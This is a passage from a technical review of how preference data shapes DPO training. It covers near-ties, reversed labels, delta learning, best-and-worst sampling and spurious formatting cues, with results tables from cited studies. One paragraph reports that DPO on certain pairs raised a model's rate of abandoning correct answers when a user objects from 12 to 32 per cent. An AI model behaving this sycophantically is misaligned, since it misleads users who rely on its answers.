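$$\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}[x] = \text{average over pairs of } \left(\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \text{average over pairs of } \tfrac{1}{4}\tanh^2(\Delta/2)$$

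where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability and Δ is now the gap in the reward model's scores. The mean is one half because each pair counts in both orders. The second expression links preference variance to label noise, since it is a quarter of the squared average label. It would be 0.0025 for a prompt whose pairs all had a gap of 0.2, and 0.145 if the gap were 2. The maximum is 0.25.

Preference variance differs by a factor of 58 between those two prompts. The bound on the gradient depends on the cube root of that variance, so the bound differs by a factor of less than 4 if everything else in it stays the same. The rest of the bound includes the maximum response length and a measure of how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters, so the rest could easily differ by that much from prompt to prompt.

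An upper bound on a gradient's size also can't show that the prompt is useful, because many small gradients that point in the same direction can move the model further than large ones that don't. For example, 400 prompts that each push the model by 0.1 in the same direction move it by 40 in total, while 400 prompts that each push it by 1 in unrelated directions typically move it by about 20.

The case for preference variance therefore rests on experiments. Guo and colleagues first paired the highest- and lowest-scoring sampled responses to each prompt, and trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. They measured the length-controlled win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a judge model decides in a model's favour, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark,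 training on the high-variance half gave a higher win rate than training on the random half in all four combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.2 and 3.4 percentage points. The high-variance half also did better than the random half in all four combinations on the Arena-Hard benchmark, but so did the low-variance half in two of them. The advantage of high-variance prompts is consistent, but in some cases it is too small to be strong evidence.

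Choosing prompts by preference variance also worked better than choosing those with the largest gap between any two responses. The improvement was 0.4 to 2.1 points in six comparisons, which used two other datasets (HH-RLHF and WebGPT) and reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs for the 10 per cent of prompts with the highest preference variance reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.3 per cent. The same model reached 32.5 per cent when trained on the whole dataset, and 24.8 per cent before either round of training. On Arena-Hard, the model trained on the selected prompts scored 30.3 and the one trained on the whole dataset scored 28.8.

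Guo and colleagues call these labels human annotations, but the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's scores. More importantly, the comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 10 per cent of the data. Overtraining on the full dataset probably doesn't explain the result, because the best checkpoint from that run was also worse. But a random tenth might have done well too, and without that control we can't tell how much of the gain came from preference variance. The measure also applies to a prompt rather than a pair, so a prompt can have high variance among freshly sampled responses while the pair stored in UltraFeedback is a near-tie.

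### Training on ties

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), Chen, Yang and colleagues tested near-ties directly. They sampled 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two distinct translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, still marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English. For a third task, summarising Reddit posts, they trained a model with DPO on all the pairs and then, for each prompt, treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin as a tie.

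Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training reduced performance on all three tasks. At nearly every distance from the reference model, training on clear pairs alone worked better, even though the translation systems that included ties were trained on twice as many pairs. Chen and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama 3 already discarded pairs of similar responses, and that the developers of Qwen2 paired the best and worst of several samples.

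In the Chinese to English training records, the implicit margins on tied pairs stayed close to zero for the whole run, so the model learned almost nothing about which response in each pair was better. Yet the gradient weights remained high, so the tied pairs kept contributing nearly their full gradient differences to the updates. The margins on the clear pairs also grew less than they did without the ties. We would expect these results if the gradients from near-ties largely cancel but still add noise.

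The ties did have one benefit: they kept the trained model closer to the reference model. This follows from the expected step. The ideal margin for a true tie is zero, so the model should keep the two responses in the same proportion as before. Ordinary DPO can represent a tie only through conflicting labels on many pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore tried two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that give ties their own probability. In one, by Rao and Kupper (1967), a labeller declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. With the resulting loss, training widens the margin on clear pairs and moves it towards zero on tied pairs.

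With either extension, the ties no longer lowered performance. The models did about as well as those trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs, and stayed closer to the reference model. They also learned to recognise ties. At β = 0.1, the Rao–Kupper version correctly classified 72 per cent of held-out tied pairs, compared with 33 per cent for ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs. The ordinary DPO model tended to assign near-certain preferences between tied responses. Labelling one of two tied responses as better discards the information that they are about equally good.

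The translation results are limited evidence about label noise, because two translations with almost equal scores may also share most of their wording. If so, the problems with the tied pairs came from small differences in wording as well as uncertain labels.

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) use the implicit margin during training to determine how much to follow each label, reverse it or hold the margin near zero, so ties need not be identified beforehand. They replaced up to 30 per cent of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that had exactly equal scores. Against ordinary DPO trained on the same data, their method won 58.3 per cent of comparisons without these ties and 68.5 per cent with 30 per cent ties. Because the DPO model also changed with the data, these figures show that the advantage of handling ties grew, but not how far DPO itself fell.

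On the unaltered dataset, the tie option mattered much less. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing it lowered the average win rate from 59.0 to 57.6 per cent, while removing the option to reverse labels lowered it to 51.6. Either UltraFeedback has few harmful ties, or ties harm DPO less than clearly wrong labels do.

### Disagreement and reversed labels

Annotators often disagree in real preference data. Cho and colleagues examined 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, and found that annotators were unanimous on only 42 per cent. In 12 per cent of pairs, most annotators favoured a tie. Their method, trained only on UltraFeedback, gave the tie option a weight of 0.100 for these tied pairs and 0.081 for unanimous pairs, a difference of about 23 per cent. A trained model's margin therefore contains some information about human uncertainty, although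 both weights were small.

The labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs disagreed with an independent reward model on 22.9 per cent of them. If the two sources made mistakes equally often and independently, each would be wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If they tended to make the same mistakes, that error rate would be higher.

Researchers usually measure the damage from wrong labels by reversing some labels on purpose. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Human Preferences Flip*, using two datasets and a 1-billion-parameter model. Real mistakes probably depend on the content, so they chose which labels to reverse with a simple statistical model based on the length of the responses, their predictability and the implicit margin. In the table, accuracy is the share of unaltered test pairs on which the trained model has a positive implicit margin, and the win rate is against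 the model before DPO.

| Labels reversed | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH-Golden accuracy | HH-Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 67.0 | 98.9 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 60.1 | 93.5 | 34.1 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 56.4 | 83.5 | 30.0 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 64.7 | 73.3 | 21.1 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 26.9 |

Accuracy falls steadily on both datasets. The UltraFeedback win rate falls to 56.4 per cent but then recovers to about 64 per cent, although by then the model can barely tell the better response from the worse. For UltraFeedback, the first row is not strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers removed the pairs with the narrowest score gaps only from the training sets in which they reversed labels.

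HH-Golden has higher-quality chosen responses and so a wider quality gap. Reversing 10 per cent of its labels cut the win rate from 87 to 34 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain this drop. Reversing the label of a pair with Δ = 0.2 lowers the chance that the label is correct from 55 to 45 per cent. If Δ = 4, the chance falls from 98 to 2 per cent, and training then favours a response that is clearly worse. Wrong labels are therefore more common near ties, but each one does more harm when the gap is wide. Xu and colleagues add that the chosen and rejected responses in HH-Golden come from distinct distributions, which they think encourages DPO to overfit.

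Other experiments also show DPO getting worse as the share of reversed labels rises. Luo and colleagues report a steady fall in quality, and *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that DPO is highly sensitive to reversed labels on safety data, with up to 30 per cent of them reversed. But both Luo and colleagues and Cho and colleagues found that their corrected methods, trained with 30 per cent of the labels reversed, could beat ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. Cho and colleagues' method had a win rate of 61.9 per cent on a set of 80 questions. The original labels probably contained many errors, although the corrections may also help by preventing extreme margins.

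None of these reversal experiments reproduces the noise that comes from small quality gaps. Xu and colleagues removed the narrowest gaps before reversing labels, and Cho and colleagues reversed labels with the same probability for every pair in their main test. Natural labelling errors are concentrated in pairs of nearly equal quality, where each error does less harm, so a dataset with 20 per cent natural errors should be less harmful than one with 20 per cent of its labels reversed at random.

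## What experiments show about the size of the quality gap

If small quality gaps make labels unreliable, wider gaps should make better training data, at least until the labels are almost always right. Several groups have tested this by varying the gap. Their conclusions seem to conflict, because one group attributes better training results to the gap and another to the quality of the chosen response.

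### Weak responses that improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues propose the *delta learning hypothesis*, which says that preference optimisation can lift a model above the level of the chosen response, provided the rejected response is worse. The hypothesis covers pairs whose chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so that imitating it would be useless or harmful.

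The simplest test used bold headings. Before training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. But using DPO to make the model prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised it to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the original average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged.

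The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Its developers had built preference data with much larger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used one small model to write every chosen response and a smaller one from the same family to write every rejected response, with no judge. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

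| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score of Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best result used responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, which was about as good as Tülu overall but scored 63.1 on a mathematics benchmark where Tülu scored 31.2, so it is not a pure case of learning from weak data. The pairs from the 1.5-billion-parameter model are better evidence that a model can learn from weaker responses. That model solved 66.2 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems and Tülu solved 76.0 per cent, yet training on its responses raised Tülu's score to 79.8 per cent.

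The labels didn't need to be very accurate. GPT-4o agreed with the labels based on model size for 80.5 per cent of pairs in the best dataset. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a slightly lower average, 62.9.

### Why the gap can point in the right direction

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. A vector $\theta^*$ determines the correct class of each input. The student and the two teachers, which supply the chosen and rejected labels, are also vectors. The accuracy of each depends only on its angle with $\theta^*$. The cosine of this angle is $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the chosen teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the rejected teacher.

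For one input $x$, the gradient of the log probability of a label $y$ (0 or 1) is $(y - p)\,x$, where $p$ is the student's predicted probability of class 1. Subtracting the gradient for the rejected label $y_r$ from the gradient for the chosen label $y_c$ cancels $p$ and leaves $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, so inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect. Over many random inputs, the average update points along $v$, the chosen teacher's unit vector minus the rejected teacher's. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, however poor both teachers are.

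The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. Training at first improves the student if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle u_0, u_v \rangle > 0$$

Here $u_0$ is the part of the student's vector (also scaled to length 1) that lies at right angles to $\theta^*$, and $u_v$ is the corresponding part of $v$. Their inner product is large only if the teachers' errors resemble the student's. In many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles to each other, so the product is usually close to zero.

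Suppose the cosines are 0.8 for the student, 0.5 for the chosen teacher and 0.3 for the rejected one, giving error rates of 20.5, 33.3 and 40.3 per cent. The useful part of κ is then 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. If all the errors are unrelated, the harmful part is typically about 0.006 in 10,000 dimensions, so the student almost certainly improves. In 100 dimensions, the harmful part is typically about 0.06, and the student gets worse about one time in eight.

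Even if we stop training at the best moment, the student's error rate in this example only falls from 20.5 to 20.4 per cent. If we train for too long, the student turns towards $v$ and its error rate approaches 45 per cent. If the two teachers' errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, as they might for two models from the same family, most of the errors cancel in $v$ and the best achievable error rate is 19.6 per cent. The same quality gap then produces an improvement about nine times as large, because the teachers are more closely related. The theorem explains why weak pairs can help, but it doesn't predict gains as large as those Geng and colleagues measured.

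### Widening the gap between generators

Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap should be by building 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Tülu's benchmark average rose with the average gap between the two models' scores until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off.

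Some datasets did not fit this pattern. The pairs with chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than expected from their gap, probably because that model was much weaker than Tülu. Training on pairs of responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made Tülu worse. In those runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good responses, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

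Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, applied the idea to models that write out their reasoning. They distinguished the gap between generators (the difference in ability between the models that write the responses) from the gap within a particular pair. To vary the gap between generators, they used s1-3B, a small reasoning model, for every rejected response and six stronger models in turn for the chosen responses. The prompts were mathematics problems, and the student was Nemotron-8B.

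A judge model scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including step coherence, which is whether each step follows from the previous one. The average gap in step coherence was 0.96 when the weakest model wrote the chosen responses and 2.08 when the strongest did. The student's mathematics scores barely depended on which model wrote the chosen responses, while its science and programming scores rose steadily with the strength of that model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student was already too good at mathematics to gain much more.

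The paper attributes the improvement in science and programming to the wider gap. But the model that produced the rejected responses stayed the same, so the chosen responses got better every time the gap widened. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the wider gap or the better chosen responses helped.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence that a quality gap between two generators can be a poor substitute for judged data. The study took a preference dataset containing responses from many models, labelled by a judge model, and regenerated the responses using one pair of models at a time. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.80 points on four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost 0.14 points on average across the model pairs when trained on the regenerated data.

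This is hard to reconcile with the Tülu result, where a single pair of models matched the judged data. The students differ in size, as do the generators, and either difference could matter. Curci and colleagues blame consistent differences in style and length between any two generators. In support of this, drawing the responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four students. The gains were modest; the largest was from 0.82 to 2.00 points.

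### Selecting pairs by the gap within them

Pairs generated by the same two models can have very different quality gaps. Lee and colleagues took 16,500 pairs with chosen responses from s1-32B and rejected ones from s1-3B, and selected those with the largest gap on one of the judge's five qualities. Training on all the pairs gave an accuracy of about 60 per cent on hard mathematics problems. Each set of 5,000 selected pairs came within 0.65 points of that, and in some tests a selected set did better than the full set. Even 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points over the untrained model. Step coherence was the most reliable quality to select on.

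The main comparison has no random set of 5,000 pairs, and neither does the experiment on preference variance by Guo and colleagues. This is a weakness because most of the benefit may come from the first few thousand pairs, whichever pairs are used.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the useful gap is simply the difference between a right and a wrong final answer. Nemotron-4B generated all the responses to 3,500 problems, and the researchers tested all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers as the chosen and rejected responses. Every combination improved the student's mathematics score, which was about 71.1 per cent before training, even when incorrect answers were preferred to correct ones. Choosing a correct answer over an incorrect one gave the best result, 73.0 per cent, and choosing one incorrect answer over another gave the worst, 71.9 per cent.

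The researchers conclude that most of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That could explain why two correct answers make a useful pair, but it doesn't easily explain the results from reversed pairs, since a solution that reaches the wrong answer will usually contain worse reasoning too. Some of the improvement probably came from training on this kind of text, whichever response the label favoured. Such training doesn't always help. When Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer a weaker model's responses to its own, its average score fell from 63.9 to 63.2.

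### The case for better chosen responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen response matters most. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two responses in each pair are independent, they show that the model with the lowest possible DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

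Training therefore favours responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. Pan and colleagues note that if β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. The trained model then reproduces the chosen responses and can't improve on them. The researchers add that a wider quality gap helps mainly because developers usually widen it by finding better chosen responses.

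But β is usually closer to 0.1, and the formula then allows the trained model to be much better than the chosen responses. Suppose response quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that its average is 0 for the reference model, $a$ for the chosen responses and $b$ for the rejected ones. The trained model's average quality is then $(a-b)/\beta$, which depends on $a$ and $b$ only through the gap between them. With $a = -1$, $b = -1.1$ and β = 0.1, the chosen responses are on average one standard deviation worse than the reference model's, yet the trained model's are one standard deviation better.

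A real model would have to learn this from data that contain few responses of that quality. It would need to work out from poor responses what makes an excellent one, and it might get this wrong, like the model that turned nearly every word into a heading. Higher-quality chosen responses reduce the need to extrapolate. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO can't change the probability of a good response that is missing from the data, but their proof treats each response separately, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. The heading experiment is a counterexample to the claim for neural networks, because no training response had anything close to 81 headings.

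Pan and colleagues also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT in their own experiments. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and varied either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. Before training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 12.7 per cent. The table gives the win rate after training on two sets of prompts.

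| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Changing the chosen response moved the win rate by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by at most 2.9. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell at every step as the rejected response improved, and so did the scores on benchmarks of general knowledge and instruction-following. Pan and colleagues' claim that the quality of the rejected response has no consistent effect therefore fits Open Assistant 2 better than UltraFeedback.

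Replacing a low-quality chosen response with the best one also widens the gap, so the researchers built more datasets to separate the two effects. With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 8.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap raised it by only 1.4 and 0.8 points. For each point on the reward model's scale, the win rate rose by 2.3 to 4.0 points with better chosen responses and by 0.3 to 0.9 points with a wider gap.

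This is strong evidence about gaps that are fairly wide. The narrowest average gap in these datasets was 1.34. If the reward model's scale matches the Bradley–Terry model, then at that gap a labeller would pick the better response about 79 per cent of the time. Pan and colleagues didn't test near-ties, where label noise is worst.

They also tested DPO with fixed chosen responses and rejected ones sampled from the model as it trained. The results were close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, with win rates of 37.6 and 35.8 per cent on UltraFeedback. This is because a model's log-probability gradients average zero over its own samples, so randomly sampled rejected responses contribute almost nothing but noise to the gradient. This argument does not apply when the rejected response comes from a weaker model, as in delta learning, or when a developer picks the worst of several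 samples.

### The best and worst of many samples

Picking the best and worst of several samples is a common way to get both a good chosen response and a wide quality gap. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that drawing more samples often makes these pairs worse. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt from four models and trained each model on its own best and worst responses. As the number of samples grew, one Llama model's results fell steadily, and none of the other models improved consistently.

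To find out why, the researchers calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the reward scores for each prompt. They then picked seven responses out of 200: the best, the worst, and those closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. They trained each of the four models on every one of the 21 possible pairings. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the chosen response across the top and the rejected one down the side.

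| | μ − 2σ | μ − σ | μ | μ + σ | μ + 2σ | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst** | 25.4 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| **μ − 2σ** | | 29.6 | 38.8 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| **μ − σ** | | | 31.3 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| **μ** | | | | 36.0 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| **μ + σ** | | | | | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| **μ + 2σ** | | | | | | 25.9 |

Both Llama models performed best when the chosen response was at μ + 2σ and the rejected response was at μ − 2σ. For both Mistral models, the most effective pairing was the best of the 200 responses as chosen and one at μ − 2σ as rejected. In all four models, a rejected response at μ − 2σ worked better than the worst of the 200.

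These results also reconcile the two sides of the argument. With the chosen response held at μ + 2σ, widening the gap from one to two standard deviations raises the win rate from 34.6 to 47.8 per cent. Widening it to three or four makes almost no further difference, which matches the levelling-off that Geng and colleagues observed. With the gap held at two standard deviations, raising the chosen response from μ to μ + 2σ increases the win rate from 38.8 to 47.8 per cent, as Pan and colleagues would expect. A narrow gap limits what a model can learn even from an excellent chosen response, but once the gap is wide enough, improving the chosen response helps more than widening the gap further.

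The size of the quality gap needed depends on the model. With the best response as chosen, moving the rejected response from μ − 2σ to μ lowered the score by 5.3 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.4 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Geng and colleagues found little benefit from chosen responses much better than the student's own, while the other two groups found a large benefit. The choice of benchmark probably explains much of this disagreement. Geng and colleagues averaged results over 11 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and programming, while the large effects in the other studies are on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares whole answers. When Pan and colleagues improved the chosen responses from low to best on UltraFeedback, accuracy in school mathematics rose by only 1.1 points. They and Xiao and colleagues also used reward models to decide which responses were better,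 and a reward model may score some of the same features highly as the AlpacaEval judge does.

It is less clear why the very worst response works so poorly as the rejected one. If the scores were exactly normally distributed, the worst of 200 would lie about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean on average, not far beyond μ − 2σ. Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss, and they suspect overfitting. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, point out that the model soon learns to separate a trivially bad response from a good one, so the pair's weight falls and it stops contributing. This explains why such a pair is wasted, but not why it does harm. The worst of 200 responses may contain mistakes that the model hardly ever makes, so the pair teaches it little about its usual mistakes.

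Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the rejected response from five samples and the chosen one from as many as compute allows. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. If scores are normally distributed, it would be nearer μ − 1.2σ, but the table suggests that this makes little difference for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 400 samples, that model's win rate was 49.1 per cent with their method, compared with 42.0 per cent when the pair was the best and worst of all 400.

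### What model builders do

*Olmo 3* adopted delta learning because there were no better responses left for the model to imitate. Further supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from Qwen3 32B lowered the model's performance, but the same responses became useful again when paired with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on a programming benchmark from 67.8 to 75.1, although an instruction-following score fell from 77.9 to 75.9. *Olmo 3* filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, on the reasoning that an incorrect rejected response may provide a useful contrast.

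Such a wide gap between generators can also pass on unwanted behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent during DPO for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that answers without long reasoning. About half of that model's preference pairs also combined a chosen response from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger Qwen model gives in to users far more often. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35 per cent, and training on them with the labels reversed produced 0.6 per cent.

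Poor results from a wide gap can come from the training setup rather than the data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that at first got worse after DPO on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network, called experts, and its training included a mechanism to spread tokens evenly among the experts. DPO improved the model once the developers switched that mechanism off.

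Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, instead filter pairs one by one. Besides their limit on relative length, they require a helpfulness gap of at least 2 points out of 10. For safety prompts, which the judge scores from 1 to 5, the chosen response must score above 3 and the gap must be at least 1.

If the scores were normally distributed, the best and worst of the four samples drawn for each prompt would differ by about two standard deviations on average. A gap of that size was already wide enough for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, so drawing more samples would help mainly by finding better responses to use as the chosen ones.

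Filters like these also change which prompts remain in the dataset. For one source of mathematics problems, the smaller LLM-jp-4 model had 5,000 pairs when it reasoned briefly and 874 when it reasoned at length. Longer reasoning probably made its four answers more consistently good, so fewer prompts produced a gap of 2 points. A limit on total length may also have removed some pairs.

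## Irrelevant differences between independently written responses

Two answers that differ widely in quality can still make a poor preference pair, because they usually differ in many other ways. One may be longer, use headings or open with an apology. The harm depends on whether such a difference correlates with the label. If headings appear about equally often in chosen and rejected responses, they add gradient noise and slow learning. If the chosen response nearly always has the headings, training teaches the model to write headings, and the model can lower the loss without learning much about quality. Researchers call this a *shortcut* or a *spurious correlation*.

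### Why more data removes only the noise

As the earlier worked example showed, using more pairs averages out random differences, but a systematic difference still affects the first update. Later training might correct this, since the model also has to fit the evidence about quality. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) examines this possibility by working out where training converges.

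They assume that a response's log probability depends on a fixed list of features, with one coefficient each, and that margins stay small. Take just two features, quality and formatting. For each pair, let $q$ be the chosen response's quality minus the rejected one's, and let $f$ be the same difference for formatting, with both scaled so that their squares average 1. Their averages are $\bar q$ and $\bar f$, and $k$ is the average of the product $qf$. For small margins, a pair's weight is about $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$, and the average gradient reaches zero when training has changed the two coefficients by

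$$\theta_q = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\bar q - k\bar f}{1-k^2}, \qquad \theta_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\bar f - k\bar q}{1-k^2}$$

The table gives some invented cases, with the coefficients in units of $2/\beta$.

| $\bar q$ | $\bar f$ | $k$ | Coefficient on quality | Coefficient on formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
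| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

In the second row, formatting favours the chosen response on average, so the model learns to prefer formatting. These numbers don't depend on the size of the dataset, and adding more pairs only brings the trained model closer to them.

Moya and colleagues conclude that an irrelevant feature "generically" gets a non-zero coefficient if it has an average difference or is correlated with a wanted feature. The third row is an important exception. Its chosen responses have more formatting, but only as much as the correlation between formatting and quality would predict, so the model learns to give formatting a coefficient of zero. This happens when labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and care only about quality. The fourth row occurs only if the label also depends on something else that formatting reveals, such as which model wrote the response. Formatting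 may also be easier for a real model to recognise than quality, and the model could then use it as a stand-in for quality even if the labellers were careful.

A shortcut does harm only when it stops predicting quality. Moya and colleagues tested this by training a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and building age only correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92 per cent of the time on similar data, 74 per cent when the researchers removed the correlation and 64 per cent when they reversed it. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25 per cent as they added training pairs.

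### Sorting pairs by edit distance

Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the argument about weak correlation. They sorted 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs by the edit distance between the two responses, divided them into six equal groups, and trained one Llama-3-8B model on each group using DPO with identical settings. The distances are fractions, and a value near 1 means the two responses share almost no text.

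| Group | Edit distance | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest) | 0.57 | 7.68 | 3.31 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 9.49 | 4.85 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 10.50 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 10.01 | 5.33 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 8.57 | 6.31 |
| 6 (most distant) | 0.95 | 7.91 | 13.00 |

In the paper's main experiments, the model scored 7.5 per cent before DPO and 16.0 per cent after DPO on the whole dataset. Training on only the most distant pairs barely improved the score, as the argument predicts. But the closest pairs gave a slightly lower score still, and the middle groups gave the best results. Even in the closest group, more than half of the text differed.

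These differences are small. The benchmark has 805 questions, so a win rate near 10 per cent has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the order of the middle groups is unreliable. The overall rise and fall is more credible because it reappeared when Jiang and colleagues trained on the same groups with a modified loss that gives extra weight to the tokens that differ. The third group again did best, at 13.27 per cent, and the two most distant groups scored 9.81 and 9.90 per cent.

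Jiang and colleagues take the rising gradient norm as a sign that DPO is sensitive to individual pairs and that the gradients may vary more. But the norm measures the whole gradient, including any part that points towards the wanted behaviour, so a larger norm doesn't necessarily mean more noise. From the first group to the third, the norm rose by almost half and the win rate improved. With the modified loss, the norm stayed between about 8.4 and 9.0 across the five more distant groups, but the win rate fell by more than three points from its peak. To measure noise, the researchers would have had to compare the gradients of separate pairs or batches within a group.

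Groups sorted by distance probably also differ in length. If distance is measured as a fraction of the longer text, a 100-word answer and a 400-word answer must be at least 0.75 apart, and a pair in which one response is 20 times as long as the other must be at least 0.95 apart. The most distant group may therefore contain many pairs of very unequal length. Unequal length alone could raise the gradient norm, because the extra tokens in the longer response have no counterparts in the shorter one to cancel their gradients. A length-controlled win rate doesn't fully remove the effect of length either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a model whose score on this measure ranged from 23 to 29 per cent when only the requested length of its answers changed. That range is twice the spread between the best and worst groups here.

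The quality gap may also change with distance. Similar answers tend to get similar scores, so the closest group probably has more near-ties and less reliable labels, which could explain its poor result even if wording has no effect. The source models may also vary with distance, because UltraFeedback draws on 17 models and two from the same family are likely to write more alike. Distance is clearly related to how useful a pair is, but testing whether distance itself matters would require varying it while holding the relative length, the score gap and the source models fixed.

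### When the writer determines the label

Irrelevant differences become systematic most easily when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, as in delta learning. Curci and colleagues derive how much a single feature then reveals. Suppose bullet points appear in a share $p_c$ of the first model's answers and a share $p_r$ of the second's. A rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses if both or neither have them, finds the chosen response with probability

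$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

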